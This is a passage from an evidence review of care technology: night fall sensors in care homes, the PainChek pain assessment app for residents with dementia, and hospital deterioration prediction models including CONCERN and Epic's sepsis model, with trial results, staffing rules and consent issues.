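The trial found no significant effect. In Ontario, monitored clients had a 30 per cent lower risk of being unable to return home, but the result was compatible with anything from a 70 per cent reduction to a 40 per cent increase. In Nova Scotia the risk was 10 per cent higher, with even greater uncertainty. The researchers had aimed for 480 pairs and left out data from after the start of the pandemic. In a small group of 37 monitored Ontario clients, the share who visited an emergency department fell from 84 per cent in the year before the trial to 65 per cent in the year after they joined.

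The Canadian trial also tested a different kind of oversight, in which alerts went only to the relative or friend, who decided whether to involve a professional. In Ontario, more than 80 per cent of these carers lived with the client and they gave well over 100 hours of care a week, so they probably learned little from a sensor. A night worker responsible for dozens of residents has more to gain from an alert.

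Night sensors could plausibly reduce falls by a modest amount, but the evidence is too weak for a manager to plan staffing as if falls will halve.

### An extra eye that keeps beeping

Care workers describe both relief and strain. In *To Have One Extra Eye*, Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 staff, 21 of them care workers, at a Swedish nursing home with 32 apartments. Staff called the system, which they carried on the phone in their pocket, an extra eye. They said it helped them reach a fallen resident sooner and notice changes in residents, and left more time for other activities during the day. Only four of the care workers had experience of night shifts, so the interviews are weaker evidence about nights.

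This home gave care workers unusual control over the tool. Half of them trained as "superusers", who set the alarms for each resident. One resident's alarm might go off when they got out of bed, and another's when they left the room or lay still for too long. Superusers also checked the logs to see how quickly colleagues responded. A possible fall alerted every care worker on duty, while routine alarms went only to the workers responsible for that group of apartments.

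These superusers clearly had a say over how the tool worked, unlike Sucharitrak's invisible human-in-the-loop. Their control also brought work, because staff had to keep watching for settings that went out of date when a resident's needs changed or somebody new moved in.

The benefits are easiest to see in dementia care. Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues (2026), in *Distant Presence*, observed staff at three Swedish care homes, interviewed 49 workers and managers at seven, and filmed five situations. One worker said residents could now go to the toilet in peace, because staff no longer had to run in after them. Another said the alarms were especially good for someone working alone, who could look at the camera image, wait two or three minutes and see whether the resident had gone back to bed.

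But the phone that spares one resident a disturbance can interrupt another. In one filmed visit, a woman is telling a care worker about the garden outside her window when an alarm sounds. The woman stops talking. The worker keeps looking at her while reaching for the phone, then looks down to read it, and the woman continues her story to the researcher behind the camera. The worker soon rejoins the conversation. This is a single case, but it shows a disruption that counting falls would miss. Another worker found the beeping "really stressful" because she had to look each time, even when she knew her own residents were safe beside her.

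Experienced workers learn which alarms they need to check. A researcher saw one worker switch off a room's alarm without going there, because she knew nobody lived in the room and guessed that a cleaner had set it off. Iversen and colleagues call this skill "alarm competence". Her override was sensible and needed no nursing judgement, but it depended on knowing the building and the people in it. Everyone in the study had worked in dementia care for at least two years, so it can't show how beginners cope. A beginner who makes fewer rounds has fewer chances to learn what a resident's ordinary night looks like.

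False alerts remain a problem in newer systems. Staff in some of the Cornish homes told evaluators that televisions, radios and creaky floors set off their sensors, and that false alerts and missed events reduced their trust. Where suppliers trained staff around the time of installation and stayed available to solve problems, staff were more confident and the alerts became part of their routine.

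Managers may not anticipate the load of notifications. Groeneveld, Dekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care*, interviewed 22 relatives, nurses, managers and other staff at two Dutch care organisations about sensors that learn the routines of people living at home. One organisation had piloted such sensors and the other had not. Interviewees at both valued the reassurance but worried about privacy and about who should act on a notification. Only those at the organisation that had run pilots raised notification overload, or the risk that small deviations would lead to unnecessary treatment.

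Uncertainty about who should act is a bigger problem in home care than in a nursing home, because no staff are on site. A daughter and a district nurse may receive the same message and each assume the other will call.

### Privacy, consent and dignity

Night checks are also intrusive. A stranger or a worker the resident barely knows opens the door several times a night, perhaps with a torch. Some residents will find a silent sensor more dignified, as the Swedish workers' comments about the toilet suggest. However, a bedside microphone can also pick up prayers, arguments, telephone calls and the voices of visitors who never agreed to be monitored.

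Designers can limit what staff see. In the nursing home that Rönning and colleagues studied, one mode showed only heat patterns in colour and another showed the room in shades of grey. Both were meant to keep the resident anonymous. The French system showed staff a still image. If they needed the recorded sequence to understand a fall, a commission from several professions had to approve access. Staff pressed a button to switch the system off when they entered the room, so that it did not film them or the care they gave. Such a button would have prevented many of the South Australian alerts for kneeling workers, if staff had remembered to press it.

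Consent is harder to design. In Dorset, each home had to explain the technology, obtain the resident's informed consent and let the resident withdraw at any time by turning off the sensor. This gives a real choice to residents who understand what the device does, but a resident with advanced dementia may not know it is there. At the Swedish home, licensed professionals followed a set procedure to assess the risks for residents who could not give informed consent, so that monitoring would be less likely to feel like a restriction. This protects residents from careless decisions, though someone else still decides for them. Iversen and colleagues cite an interview study in which people with dementia were seldom aware of the technology around them, while their relatives felt that it made life easier and safer.

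Agreeing to a sensor is also different from agreeing to fewer visits. Older people in earlier research accepted monitoring if it made them feel safer, but they feared losing human contact. A home that plans to cut its rounds should say so when it asks residents for consent, and should keep visiting those who prefer visits.

Monitoring can change how people behave, even when nobody misuses the data. Iversen and colleagues describe Berridge's interviews with older people who had sensors at home. Some became hyper-vigilant to avoid distracting their families with unnecessary alerts. The system in effect policed ordinary behaviour, such as a long afternoon nap or a long stay in the bathroom. A tool that learns what is normal for a person may be gentler than one with fixed limits, but the person may still have to explain a change of habit.

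### When saved time becomes fewer staff

If sensors replace night checks, someone has to decide how staff will use the time saved. South West London ICB's *AI in care homes to reduce falls and hospital stays* reports a pilot that cut unnecessary night checks by 75 per cent and freed time worth about £13,000 a year for each staff member. That is more than half a full-time worker's yearly pay on the British minimum wage, and it seems too high to be the net saving in most homes.

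A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that staff check 40 residents four times a night and spend two minutes on each visit. The rounds take five hours and 20 minutes, so cutting three-quarters of them saves four hours. If the sensors produced as many false alerts in a night as the South Australian system did in a day, answering them at five minutes each would take two and three-quarter hours. That would leave a saving of a little over an hour, shared between everyone on duty.

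Japan allows some care homes that use technology to operate with fewer staff. Its long-term care insurance scheme normally requires at least one full-time-equivalent care or nursing worker for every three residents who need care. Since April 2024, private residential homes that provide care under the scheme have been able to apply to reduce that minimum to 0.9. A home with 60 such residents could then employ 18 full-time-equivalent workers instead of 20.

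To qualify for the lower ratio, the home must put monitoring devices in every room, give care workers headsets or similar equipment to talk to each other, and use software for care records. It must divide work sensibly, for example by giving cleaning and bed-making to assistants, and have a committee review safety. It must also try the new arrangement for at least three months beforehand and show with data that care has not suffered and that the burden on staff has eased.

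Asking for data is a good idea, but the test has the same weakness as Dorset's pilot. A single home compares itself before and after, over a short period, and has a financial reason to find no problems. Serious harm is too rare in one home for three months of records to show much.

Japan relaxed night staffing earlier, in 2021, for traditional special nursing homes, which look after people with high care needs. If every resident has a monitoring device and all night staff carry communication equipment, a home with 26 to 60 residents can average 1.6 workers overnight instead of the two previously required. One worker can therefore be alone with all the residents for part of the night.

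Research on Japanese homes gives a more hopeful picture of technology's effect on jobs. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), by the economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed nursing homes over time and recorded which robots they used, counting monitoring systems as robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept staff more easily. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for non-regular workers, who include part-time and temporary staff. Homes that adopted robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, and their care workers shifted effort towards tasks that need human touch.

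These are associations, and homes that buy robots may already be growing or better managed. The staffing rules may matter even more. Most of the homes' experience predates the 2024 change. Until then, a home needed at least one worker for every three residents, however many sensors it had. Under a fixed minimum, homes cannot use the time that sensors save to cut staff any further, so workers can spend it with residents. Once the minimum falls by a tenth, the technology must save a tenth of all working time before residents gain anything.

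Staffing also limits how useful an alert can be. If two residents fall at opposite ends of a home at night, the sensors can signal both falls within seconds, but a lone worker can help only one resident at a time.

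## PainChek: a pain assessment app used by care workers

Pain is harder to check than a fall because only the resident feels it, and people with advanced dementia often cannot tell anyone they are in pain. PainChek is a phone and tablet app that estimates their pain from a short face scan and a checklist that the worker fills in. Researchers first tested it in Australia as the electronic Pain Assessment Tool, and a Sydney company, PainChek Ltd, now sells it. Care workers and nurses both use it.

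### Pain that residents cannot report

Estimates of how many nursing home residents with dementia are in pain range from 10 to 80 per cent, according to a review of 25 studies cited by Félix, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia*. A resident who cannot describe pain may shout, hit out or push away the person washing her, and staff can easily mistake this for a symptom of dementia. According to *Behavioral Pain Assessment Implementation in Long-Term Care Using a Tablet App*, such residents often receive psychotropic drugs, which act on mood and behaviour, instead of painkillers. Some of these drugs, such as benzodiazepines, make falls more likely.

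Paper pain scales already exist. On the Abbey Pain Scale, a trained nurse spends about a minute rating six signs, such as facial expression and changes in behaviour, from 0 to 3. A total of 3 or more indicates pain. Cheryl Baird, a former director of quality at Orchard Care Homes in northern England, called the way nurses completed it a "tick-box exercise", according to OODA Loop's *AI is changing how we quantify pain*. Brett and Severn, who reviewed PainChek for Canada's health technology agency, mention gender bias in how people recognise pain in a face, and suggest that automating this recognition could reduce the bias.

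### One assessment, step by step

The worker first records whether the resident is at rest or has just moved, then points the camera at the resident's face for three seconds. The software checks for nine small muscle movements associated with pain:

- lowering the brow
- raising the cheeks
- tightening the eyelids
- wrinkling the nose
- raising the upper lip
- pulling the corners of the lips
- stretching the mouth sideways
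- parting the lips
- closing the eyes

The facial movements PainChek looks for come from a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System. Trained people can code these movements by eye, but *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as too slow for clinical practice. The app discards the images after analysing them.

The worker then answers 33 yes-or-no questions in five groups. Nine are about the voice (such as groaning or crying), seven about movement (restlessness, guarding part of the body), seven about behaviour (aggression, fear of touch), four about activity (resisting care, altered sleep) and six about the body (sweating, a painful injury). Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) list all the items in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* and note that the app defines each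 one.

Every sign adds one point, so a scream counts the same as a sigh. The app adds up the points and reports a category: no pain (0–6), mild (7–11), moderate (12–15) or severe (16–42).

The result does not show where the pain is or what is causing it. A nurse still has to look for a cause, such as a pressure ulcer, and arrange treatment. Someone should repeat the assessment later to see whether the treatment worked. One of the Portuguese staff who tested the app for Félix and colleagues asked for automatic reminders to reassess.

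### How much of the score is the machine's

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia and an arthritic hip has just moved from her bed to a wheelchair. Her regular care worker knows that she has slept badly all week and has begun to resist care, but an agency worker on a first shift does not.

| Group of signs | Who scores it | What they record | Regular worker | Agency worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
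| Face | Software | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids, parted lips | 3 | 3 |
| Voice | Worker | Groaning | 1 | 1 |
| Movement | Worker | Guarding the hip | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour | Worker | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Activity | Worker | Resisting care, altered sleep | 2 | 0 |
| Body | Worker | Painful medical condition | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8 (mild pain)** | **6 (no pain)** |

The face scan is identical in both assessments, and the category changes only because of what the worker knows. The software contributes three of the eight points in the first assessment. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) count six items that require the worker to know about the person's previous week, including the two that the agency worker missed.

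The software can add at most nine of the 42 points. It could report mild pain without any signs recorded by the worker if it detected seven of its nine facial movements, but moderate pain requires the worker to record at least three signs, and severe pain at least seven. The software's points can still change the result, because without them the regular worker's total would be 5, which counts as no pain.

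The care worker therefore makes most of the judgements behind a PainChek score. This makes oversight unusual, because the worker is also the person best placed to question the result.

### Agreement with the Abbey scale

Most of the research tests whether PainChek gives the same answer as the Abbey scale. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* reports that the first Australian studies had samples of 40 and 34 people. Babicova and colleagues then tested the app in one British care home, where a researcher used PainChek while a nurse who had worked there for six years independently used the Abbey scale. They made 302 paired assessments of 22 residents.

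PainChek's ratings agreed well with those from the Abbey scale. Kappa, which is 0 when two sets of ratings match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.84 after movement and 0.64 at rest. The ratings agreed partly because PainChek's developers calibrated its cut-offs against the Abbey scale and because the two tools record many of the same signs.

The largest validation study took place in five American nursing homes, four of them in Iowa. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with each tool, without seeing each other's results. The study analysed data from 103 residents, each assessed in up to ten weekly sessions. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page for users, reports the results.

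| Pain category | Agreement with the Abbey scale | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower end of interval above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower end of interval above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The study set easier targets for moderate and severe pain than for mild pain. If it had required the lower end of the interval to pass 73 per cent for these categories too, PainChek would have missed both targets. The company does warn users that few residents had severe pain and that the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

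PainChek was also inconsistent across repeated assessments, giving the same category 66.7 per cent of the time. The second result matched the first for 56 per cent of assessments that initially found mild pain and 25 per cent of those that found severe pain. Some residents' pain may have changed between assessments. The Abbey scale was even less consistent on a related measure (0.59 against PainChek's 0.73, where 1 is perfect), which limits how closely any tool can agree with it. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found limited evidence for the Abbey scale overall.

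The least favourable results for PainChek come from Sampson and colleagues' study of 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. PainChek found pain at rest in 14 per cent of readings, while the Abbey scale found it in 43 per cent of patients and the PAINAD scale in 40 per cent.

PainChek and the Abbey scale put patients in the same category 60 per cent of the time. An app that always reported "no pain" would have matched the Abbey scale about 57 per cent of the time. The two sets of scores were fairly closely correlated (0.76), so PainChek's cut-offs probably cause much of the disagreement over categories.

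Two people using PainChek on the same patient at rest chose the same category 78 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Both raters chose "no pain" so often that they would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance. Agreement rose to 87 per cent when the researchers removed the six items that depend on knowing the patient's previous week, though kappa remained low at 0.28.

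Sampson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the app is valid and reliable for hospital patients. Their study was a demanding test of the app because researchers made the assessments instead of staff who knew the patients, and 39 per cent of the patients had mild or very mild dementia. The study also can't show which tool was right, because it had no self-reports to compare them with. But if the Abbey scale is good enough to validate PainChek, a gap this large counts against the app's cut-offs, at least in hospitals.

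Sampson and colleagues list only university and hospital affiliations, which is unusual in this research. Jeffery Hughes, who helped develop the tool and co-wrote the British care home study, lists PainChek Ltd as an affiliation on several later papers. The company ran the American study through a contractor, according to Gray's *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience*. Device makers normally have to pay for such studies, and this one had sensible protections. The raters worked blind, the targets were set in advance, and the company published the target it missed. The developer's involvement matters more for claims about benefit, where the study designs are weaker.

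### Whether residents are better off

Even an app whose scores matched the Abbey scale perfectly would not help residents if nurses and doctors didn't act on them. In 2021, Babicova and colleagues knew of no study that had measured PainChek's effect on residents' health or treatment.

The most detailed evidence since then comes from Orchard Care Homes. *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress in people* (Baird, Miller and colleagues, 2023) compared April to September 2020 with the same months of 2021 in a specialist dementia unit that introduced PainChek in January 2021. Twenty-four people lived there at some point during the evaluation.

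| Measure | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents on regular pain relief | 21.7% | 48.1% |
| Residents on antipsychotics | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| "When required" benzodiazepine doses (six-month average) | 46 | 23.2 |
| Distress events per resident | 14.5 | 10.6 |

These are large improvements, but PainChek was only one part of the programme. The unit had one worker for every three residents by day, compared with about one for every six elsewhere in the home. Staff had six days of training, and residents spent more time outdoors and had better treatment for constipation. A team that included a pharmacist and mental health specialists also began meeting in January 2021, and it reviewed every resident's antipsychotics at least every six weeks. These reviews alone could explain much of the fall in antipsychotic use.

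The study had no comparison group, and residents moved in and out between the two periods. The first period also fell in the early months of the pandemic. Orchard staff and two of the researchers behind PainChek, including Hughes, wrote the study. It is good evidence that the whole programme was worth trying, but it gives little evidence of what the app added.

PainChek's *Reducing Falls and Strengthening Care Home Resilience* reports 45 per cent fewer falls within six months among residents with lower-body arthritis whom staff assessed four times a day. These residents were already falling often, so part of the drop could be regression to the mean, as in Dorset.

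Four assessments a day would also take up to eight minutes of staff time per resident, based on the company's figure of under two minutes each. In the Portuguese test an assessment took 5.6 minutes, so four would take about 22 minutes. That test probably overstates the time, because the staff were new to the app and had to describe aloud what they were doing.

PainChek can only detect pain in residents whom staff choose to assess. Digital Health's *Facial recognition tech for pain management trialled in Bedfordshire* (2024) reports that 39 users in six English care homes made 152 assessments in three months and found pain in 124 of them (82 per cent). That is about four assessments per user, so staff may have used the app mainly on residents they already thought were in pain. If so, a score can help persuade a doctor to prescribe, but residents whose pain nobody suspects would still go unassessed.

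Better evidence may come from the wider scheme in Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes. NIHR ARC East of England's *Evaluation of PainChek and Robopets in Bedfordshire, Luton, and Milton Keynes* describes more than £1 million of public money for PainChek and robotic pets. The University of Hertfordshire planned to study the scheme for nearly two years.

### What the regulators cleared

The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared PainChek through its route for devices with no equivalent on the market. The clearance allows trained doctors, nurses, therapists, psychologists and certified nursing assistants to use the app with non-verbal nursing home residents who have moderate to severe dementia. The app is available only on prescription, and the FDA treats it as an aid to assessment, not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

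The FDA identified two main dangers. A falsely high score could lead to inappropriate treatment, and a falsely low one could leave pain untreated. The agency required clinical testing against a reference standard, checks on the software, and evidence that intended users could operate the app and interpret its output from the instructions alone. The label must describe the test results, the limitations and the risks of misreading a score. The order does not require evidence that the app changes treatment or reduces pain, and the FDA cleared the app even though it missed the target for mild pain.

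Other regulators had cleared the app earlier, for a somewhat different range of users. Babicova and colleagues describe it as a Class 1 device, the lowest-risk class, with clearance in Australia, Europe, Canada and Singapore. PainChek's *Introduction* for Australian users describes it as an aid for "clinicians and carers". The American label refers to healthcare professionals but includes nursing assistants among them.

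PainChek puts nursing assistants in an awkward position. Its maker wants qualified professionals to interpret the results in light of everything else they know about the resident, and American delegation rules do not let nurses hand that judgement to assistants. It makes sense for the assistant to record signs and the nurse to decide what they mean. A category such as "no pain" blurs that division because it reads like a conclusion.

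The app is harder to use correctly than its simple design suggests. Félix and colleagues gave 19 staff, seven of them nurse assistants, two training sessions of two hours each. All but one then completed a pain assessment in a simulation, but seven made mistakes when filling in the groups of signs. Only eight managed to interrupt an assessment and save it for later, and seven failed to save it at all. Interruptions are routine on a real shift, so trouble with saving could matter more in a care home than in the simulation.

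### Faces the software may misread

The face scan relies on facial movement. In the American edition of its *Introduction*, PainChek tells users not to use the automated scan for people who cannot fully show facial expressions, for example because of a stroke, facial palsy or Parkinson's disease. The Australian edition lists the same conditions as "precautions", which leaves more to the worker's discretion.

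A woman with the same painful hip as in the worked example, but with a face stiffened by Parkinson's disease, might score nothing on the face, and her total would be 5 instead of 8. There is little evidence on such residents. The British care home study excluded people with Parkinson's disease, and the first two Australian studies each included about two people with Parkinson's-related dementia.

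Medicines can have a similar effect. PainChek's *Introduction* to its web portal advises caution with people whose expressions are altered by severe mental illness or the medication for it. Antipsychotics can stiffen the face, and three-quarters of the residents in Orchard's unit were taking them in 2020. The scan may therefore be least reliable for some of the people who might need fewer antipsychotics if their pain were assessed better. Social Care Wales' *Artificial intelligence pain assessment app pilot in Gwent care homes* reports that homes in Gwent, south Wales, extended the app's use from people with dementia to people with learning disabilities and mental health problems. Some homes adopted it long term before researchers had finished evaluating it.

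Dementia itself seems to be a smaller problem, since Sampson and colleagues cite research that found facial coding works equally well in people with and without it. If a resident's face moves little, the worker can switch to manual mode and score the face by eye, but they cannot see expressions that the resident's muscles do not make.

There is little evidence on how well PainChek works across skin tones. The company acknowledges that its American sample was less diverse than the US population, but reports that race and ethnicity did not affect the results, and cites research that people of different groups show pain with the same core expressions. This does not show whether a camera detects those expressions equally well on darker skin, especially in a dim bedroom. Of the 22 residents in the British care home study, 21 were White British. The London sample was more mixed, with 14 Black patients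 among the 61 whose ethnicity was known, but the paper does not report agreement for them separately.

PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions* lists poor light, too much movement, and agitation or distress among the reasons the scan sometimes cannot run, and tells users to switch to another observational scale if repeated attempts fail. Residents in severe pain are probably among the most likely to be agitated, so a home that adopts the app still needs staff who can use a paper scale.

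### When a low score ends the enquiry

PainChek classifies a resident with six signs of pain as having "no pain". A worker who trusts the app may stop looking for pain, which is a form of automation bias, and a nurse who sees only the category has no reason to check. High scores are likely to reach someone who can act on them, but low scores may stay in the record.

Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional*, analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents, 93 per cent of them made in Australia. Just under half of the residents never scored above 6, although the average was about 24 assessments each. Many may have had no pain, but the London results suggest that this cut-off could also miss some pain. Residents with more pain also showed more of the behaviours that strain staff, such as resisting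 care. This is weak evidence of a link, as Hoti, Vahia and colleagues acknowledge, because those behaviours are themselves items in the pain score.

The best argument for the app is that many residents would otherwise get no proper assessment. A busy nurse can easily set aside a care worker's feeling that a woman "isn't herself", but can compare a recorded score with last week's. The checklist may also help inexperienced workers notice signs they would otherwise miss. These benefits are plausible but depend mostly on the questions and the record, so a well-designed digital checklist without the face scan might provide many of them.

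The timing of an assessment also matters. NHS England reports that care staff use PainChek more consistently when it is part of everyday care, such as a medication round. But residents are often sitting still when they are given their medicines, and pain shows more clearly after movement. Care workers wash, dress and transfer residents, so they are better placed than most nurses to carry out the assessment.

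Providers can also limit the harm from a score that is too low by asking workers to report any resident they believe is in pain, whatever the app's result. The nurse can then check which signs the worker recorded in the stored assessment and examine the resident.

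## Predictions that a patient is getting worse: a trial and an experiment with nurses

A PainChek score describes a resident's current condition, while an early warning system estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously ill in the coming hours or days. A worker therefore can't confirm the estimate just by going to the room. The best evidence on these systems comes from hospitals, where nurses and doctors see the predictions and care workers usually don't.

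Two American studies from 2025 seem to conflict. In a trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays, fewer patients died in units where staff could see a risk score. In an experiment with nursing students and nurses, misleading predictions made participants' judgements far worse than having no prediction.

### From patient records to a risk score

The simplest early warning systems are points tables. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for example, gives points for each vital sign outside its normal range, such as a fast pulse or a low oxygen level, and a high total prompts staff to get help. A nurse can add up the score on paper and see which measurements raised it. But vital signs often don't change until the patient is already seriously unwell.

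Newer systems use machine learning. Developers mark which past patients died or needed intensive care, then fit a model to the patterns in their records that came before those events. The model processes each current patient's record at regular intervals and produces a number or a colour. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, one such system went live at Duke University's hospitals in May 2025. It takes in new data every 20 minutes and estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours.

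Developers often report a model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later deteriorates than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUC can still give many false alerts if the event is rare, for the same reason that most fall alerts in South Australia were false.

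### Charting as a sign of worry

Nurses often sense that something is wrong before a patient's vital signs change. In *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses in four hospital units rate their worry about patients on a five-point scale, and found that the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. But rating patients adds to nurses' paperwork, and doctors rarely look at the comments nurses type into a record.

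Researchers at Columbia University and several partner institutions developed CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), which infers nurses' worry about a patient from what they already record. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, describe a version that uses how often and when nurses make entries and ignores the measured values. Fifteen of its inputs are actions, such as taking a blood pressure, commenting on an oxygen reading, giving an "as needed" medicine or withholding a scheduled one. The model treats each action differently depending on whether it happened at a common or an uncommon time. Another 21 inputs come from the content of nursing notes, such as mentions of chest pain or an abnormal mental state, and four describe the timing.

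*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples of how this works. Suppose a nurse notices a subtle change in a patient and checks his vital signs every two hours, although the unit's policy requires checks only every six. She also withholds his metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because his pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A points table would give him few points or none, since a pulse of 60 is normal for most people, but CONCERN would register the extra checks and the withheld drug.

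Comments on oxygen readings were a particularly strong signal. Nurses explained that they write them when they keep adjusting a patient's extra oxygen to hold the reading at a normal level. The recorded number then looks normal while the patient is getting worse.

In the trial version, the software processed the past 24 hours of records every hour and showed a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The icon did not interrupt staff, but they could double-click it to see which factors had produced the score and how the score had changed over up to three days.

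The claim that CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods comes from the 2021 analysis of past records, although Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* credits it to the trial. In the 2021 analysis, a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high score from NEWS, or from a similar points table, six hours before. This 42-hour difference does not mean that staff gained 42 hours for each patient.

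CONCERN reverses the usual order of oversight, because the nurse makes a judgement first and the software then passes it on to the rest of the team. The score therefore can't be an independent check on the nurse, because if she has missed something, she will chart as normal and the icon will probably stay green.

### What happened in the trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units, 37 to display the score and 37 to continue with usual care. The trial is called cluster-randomised because it assigned whole units. It ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025.

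| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | Not significant |

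Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The paper reports an 11.2 per cent reduction in length of stay, but its averages and its adjusted ratio both give a reduction of 8.6 per cent.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, the score would prevent one death for every 250 patients in units that have it. The rise in intensive care transfers is probably part of how the score helped, since staff who act sooner will move some patients sooner. But some of those patients might have recovered without intensive care.

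This is much stronger evidence than any available for fall sensors or PainChek, though there is reason for caution. The analysis counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay, so the 181 deaths exclude patients who went to intensive care and died there. More patients in the CONCERN units went to intensive care, which could make the result look better than it was, but this bias is probably small. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than it did, and about 58 fewer intensive care transfers. Even if all 58 additional transferred patients had died, the group would still have had about 75 fewer deaths than expected.

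The exclusions are harder to assess. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients in palliative care and those with an order not to resuscitate, if the order came before any of the events the trial measured. Some patients received these orders after they reached the unit. A red icon might lead a doctor to discuss resuscitation earlier, and if the patient declined it and later died, the death would not be counted. That would lower the death count in the CONCERN units without saving anyone. There is no sign that this happened often, but it could account for part of the difference.

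The researchers had planned to compare units over time, but so many patients moved between units that they analysed individual stays instead. The plan also allowed them to update the model every three months, in case nurses changed their charting once they knew that software was processing it. After an interim check at the first site, they kept the same version throughout.

Charting habits could still cause problems elsewhere. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who admires the trial, points out that charting varies between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, staff may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. The software would then detect a nurse's worry late, when the unit is under the most pressure.

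*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, describes another risk, a feedback loop. If a model uses vital sign checks as an input, a high score can prompt more checks, which can keep the score high.

An accurate prediction is not enough to help patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of prediction tools, describes an earlier randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The trial's alerts were highly specific for death and intensive care transfer, but sending them to the nurse manager did not improve outcomes. CONCERN showed its score to everyone on the clinical team who could act on it, which may be one reason it did better.

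### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Most hospitals do not use CONCERN and are more likely to have a tool from their records software supplier. The best-known is the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, often without testing it on their own patients.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Outside researchers found an AUC of 0.63 in a 2021 validation, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*. Results from later studies varied widely, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the studies it included.

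One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating that suspicion. CONCERN also uses clinicians' actions, but it passes one person's concern to colleagues who may not know about it.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that hospitals can tune to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, and it outperformed the original at all of them. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

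| Health system | AUC | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

At these thresholds the new model still missed four cases in ten, and most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its AUC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital copying Emory's setting of 37 could miss many cases that Michigan's setting of 14 would catch.

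The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Depending on the site, between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases occurred before the model could help. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally, to silence repeat alerts and to have nurses screen flagged patients at the bedside. Their study did not measure whether the alerts save lives.

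Although the new model is better, Epic counted more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the original as of August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one for live predictions.

### When the prediction is wrong

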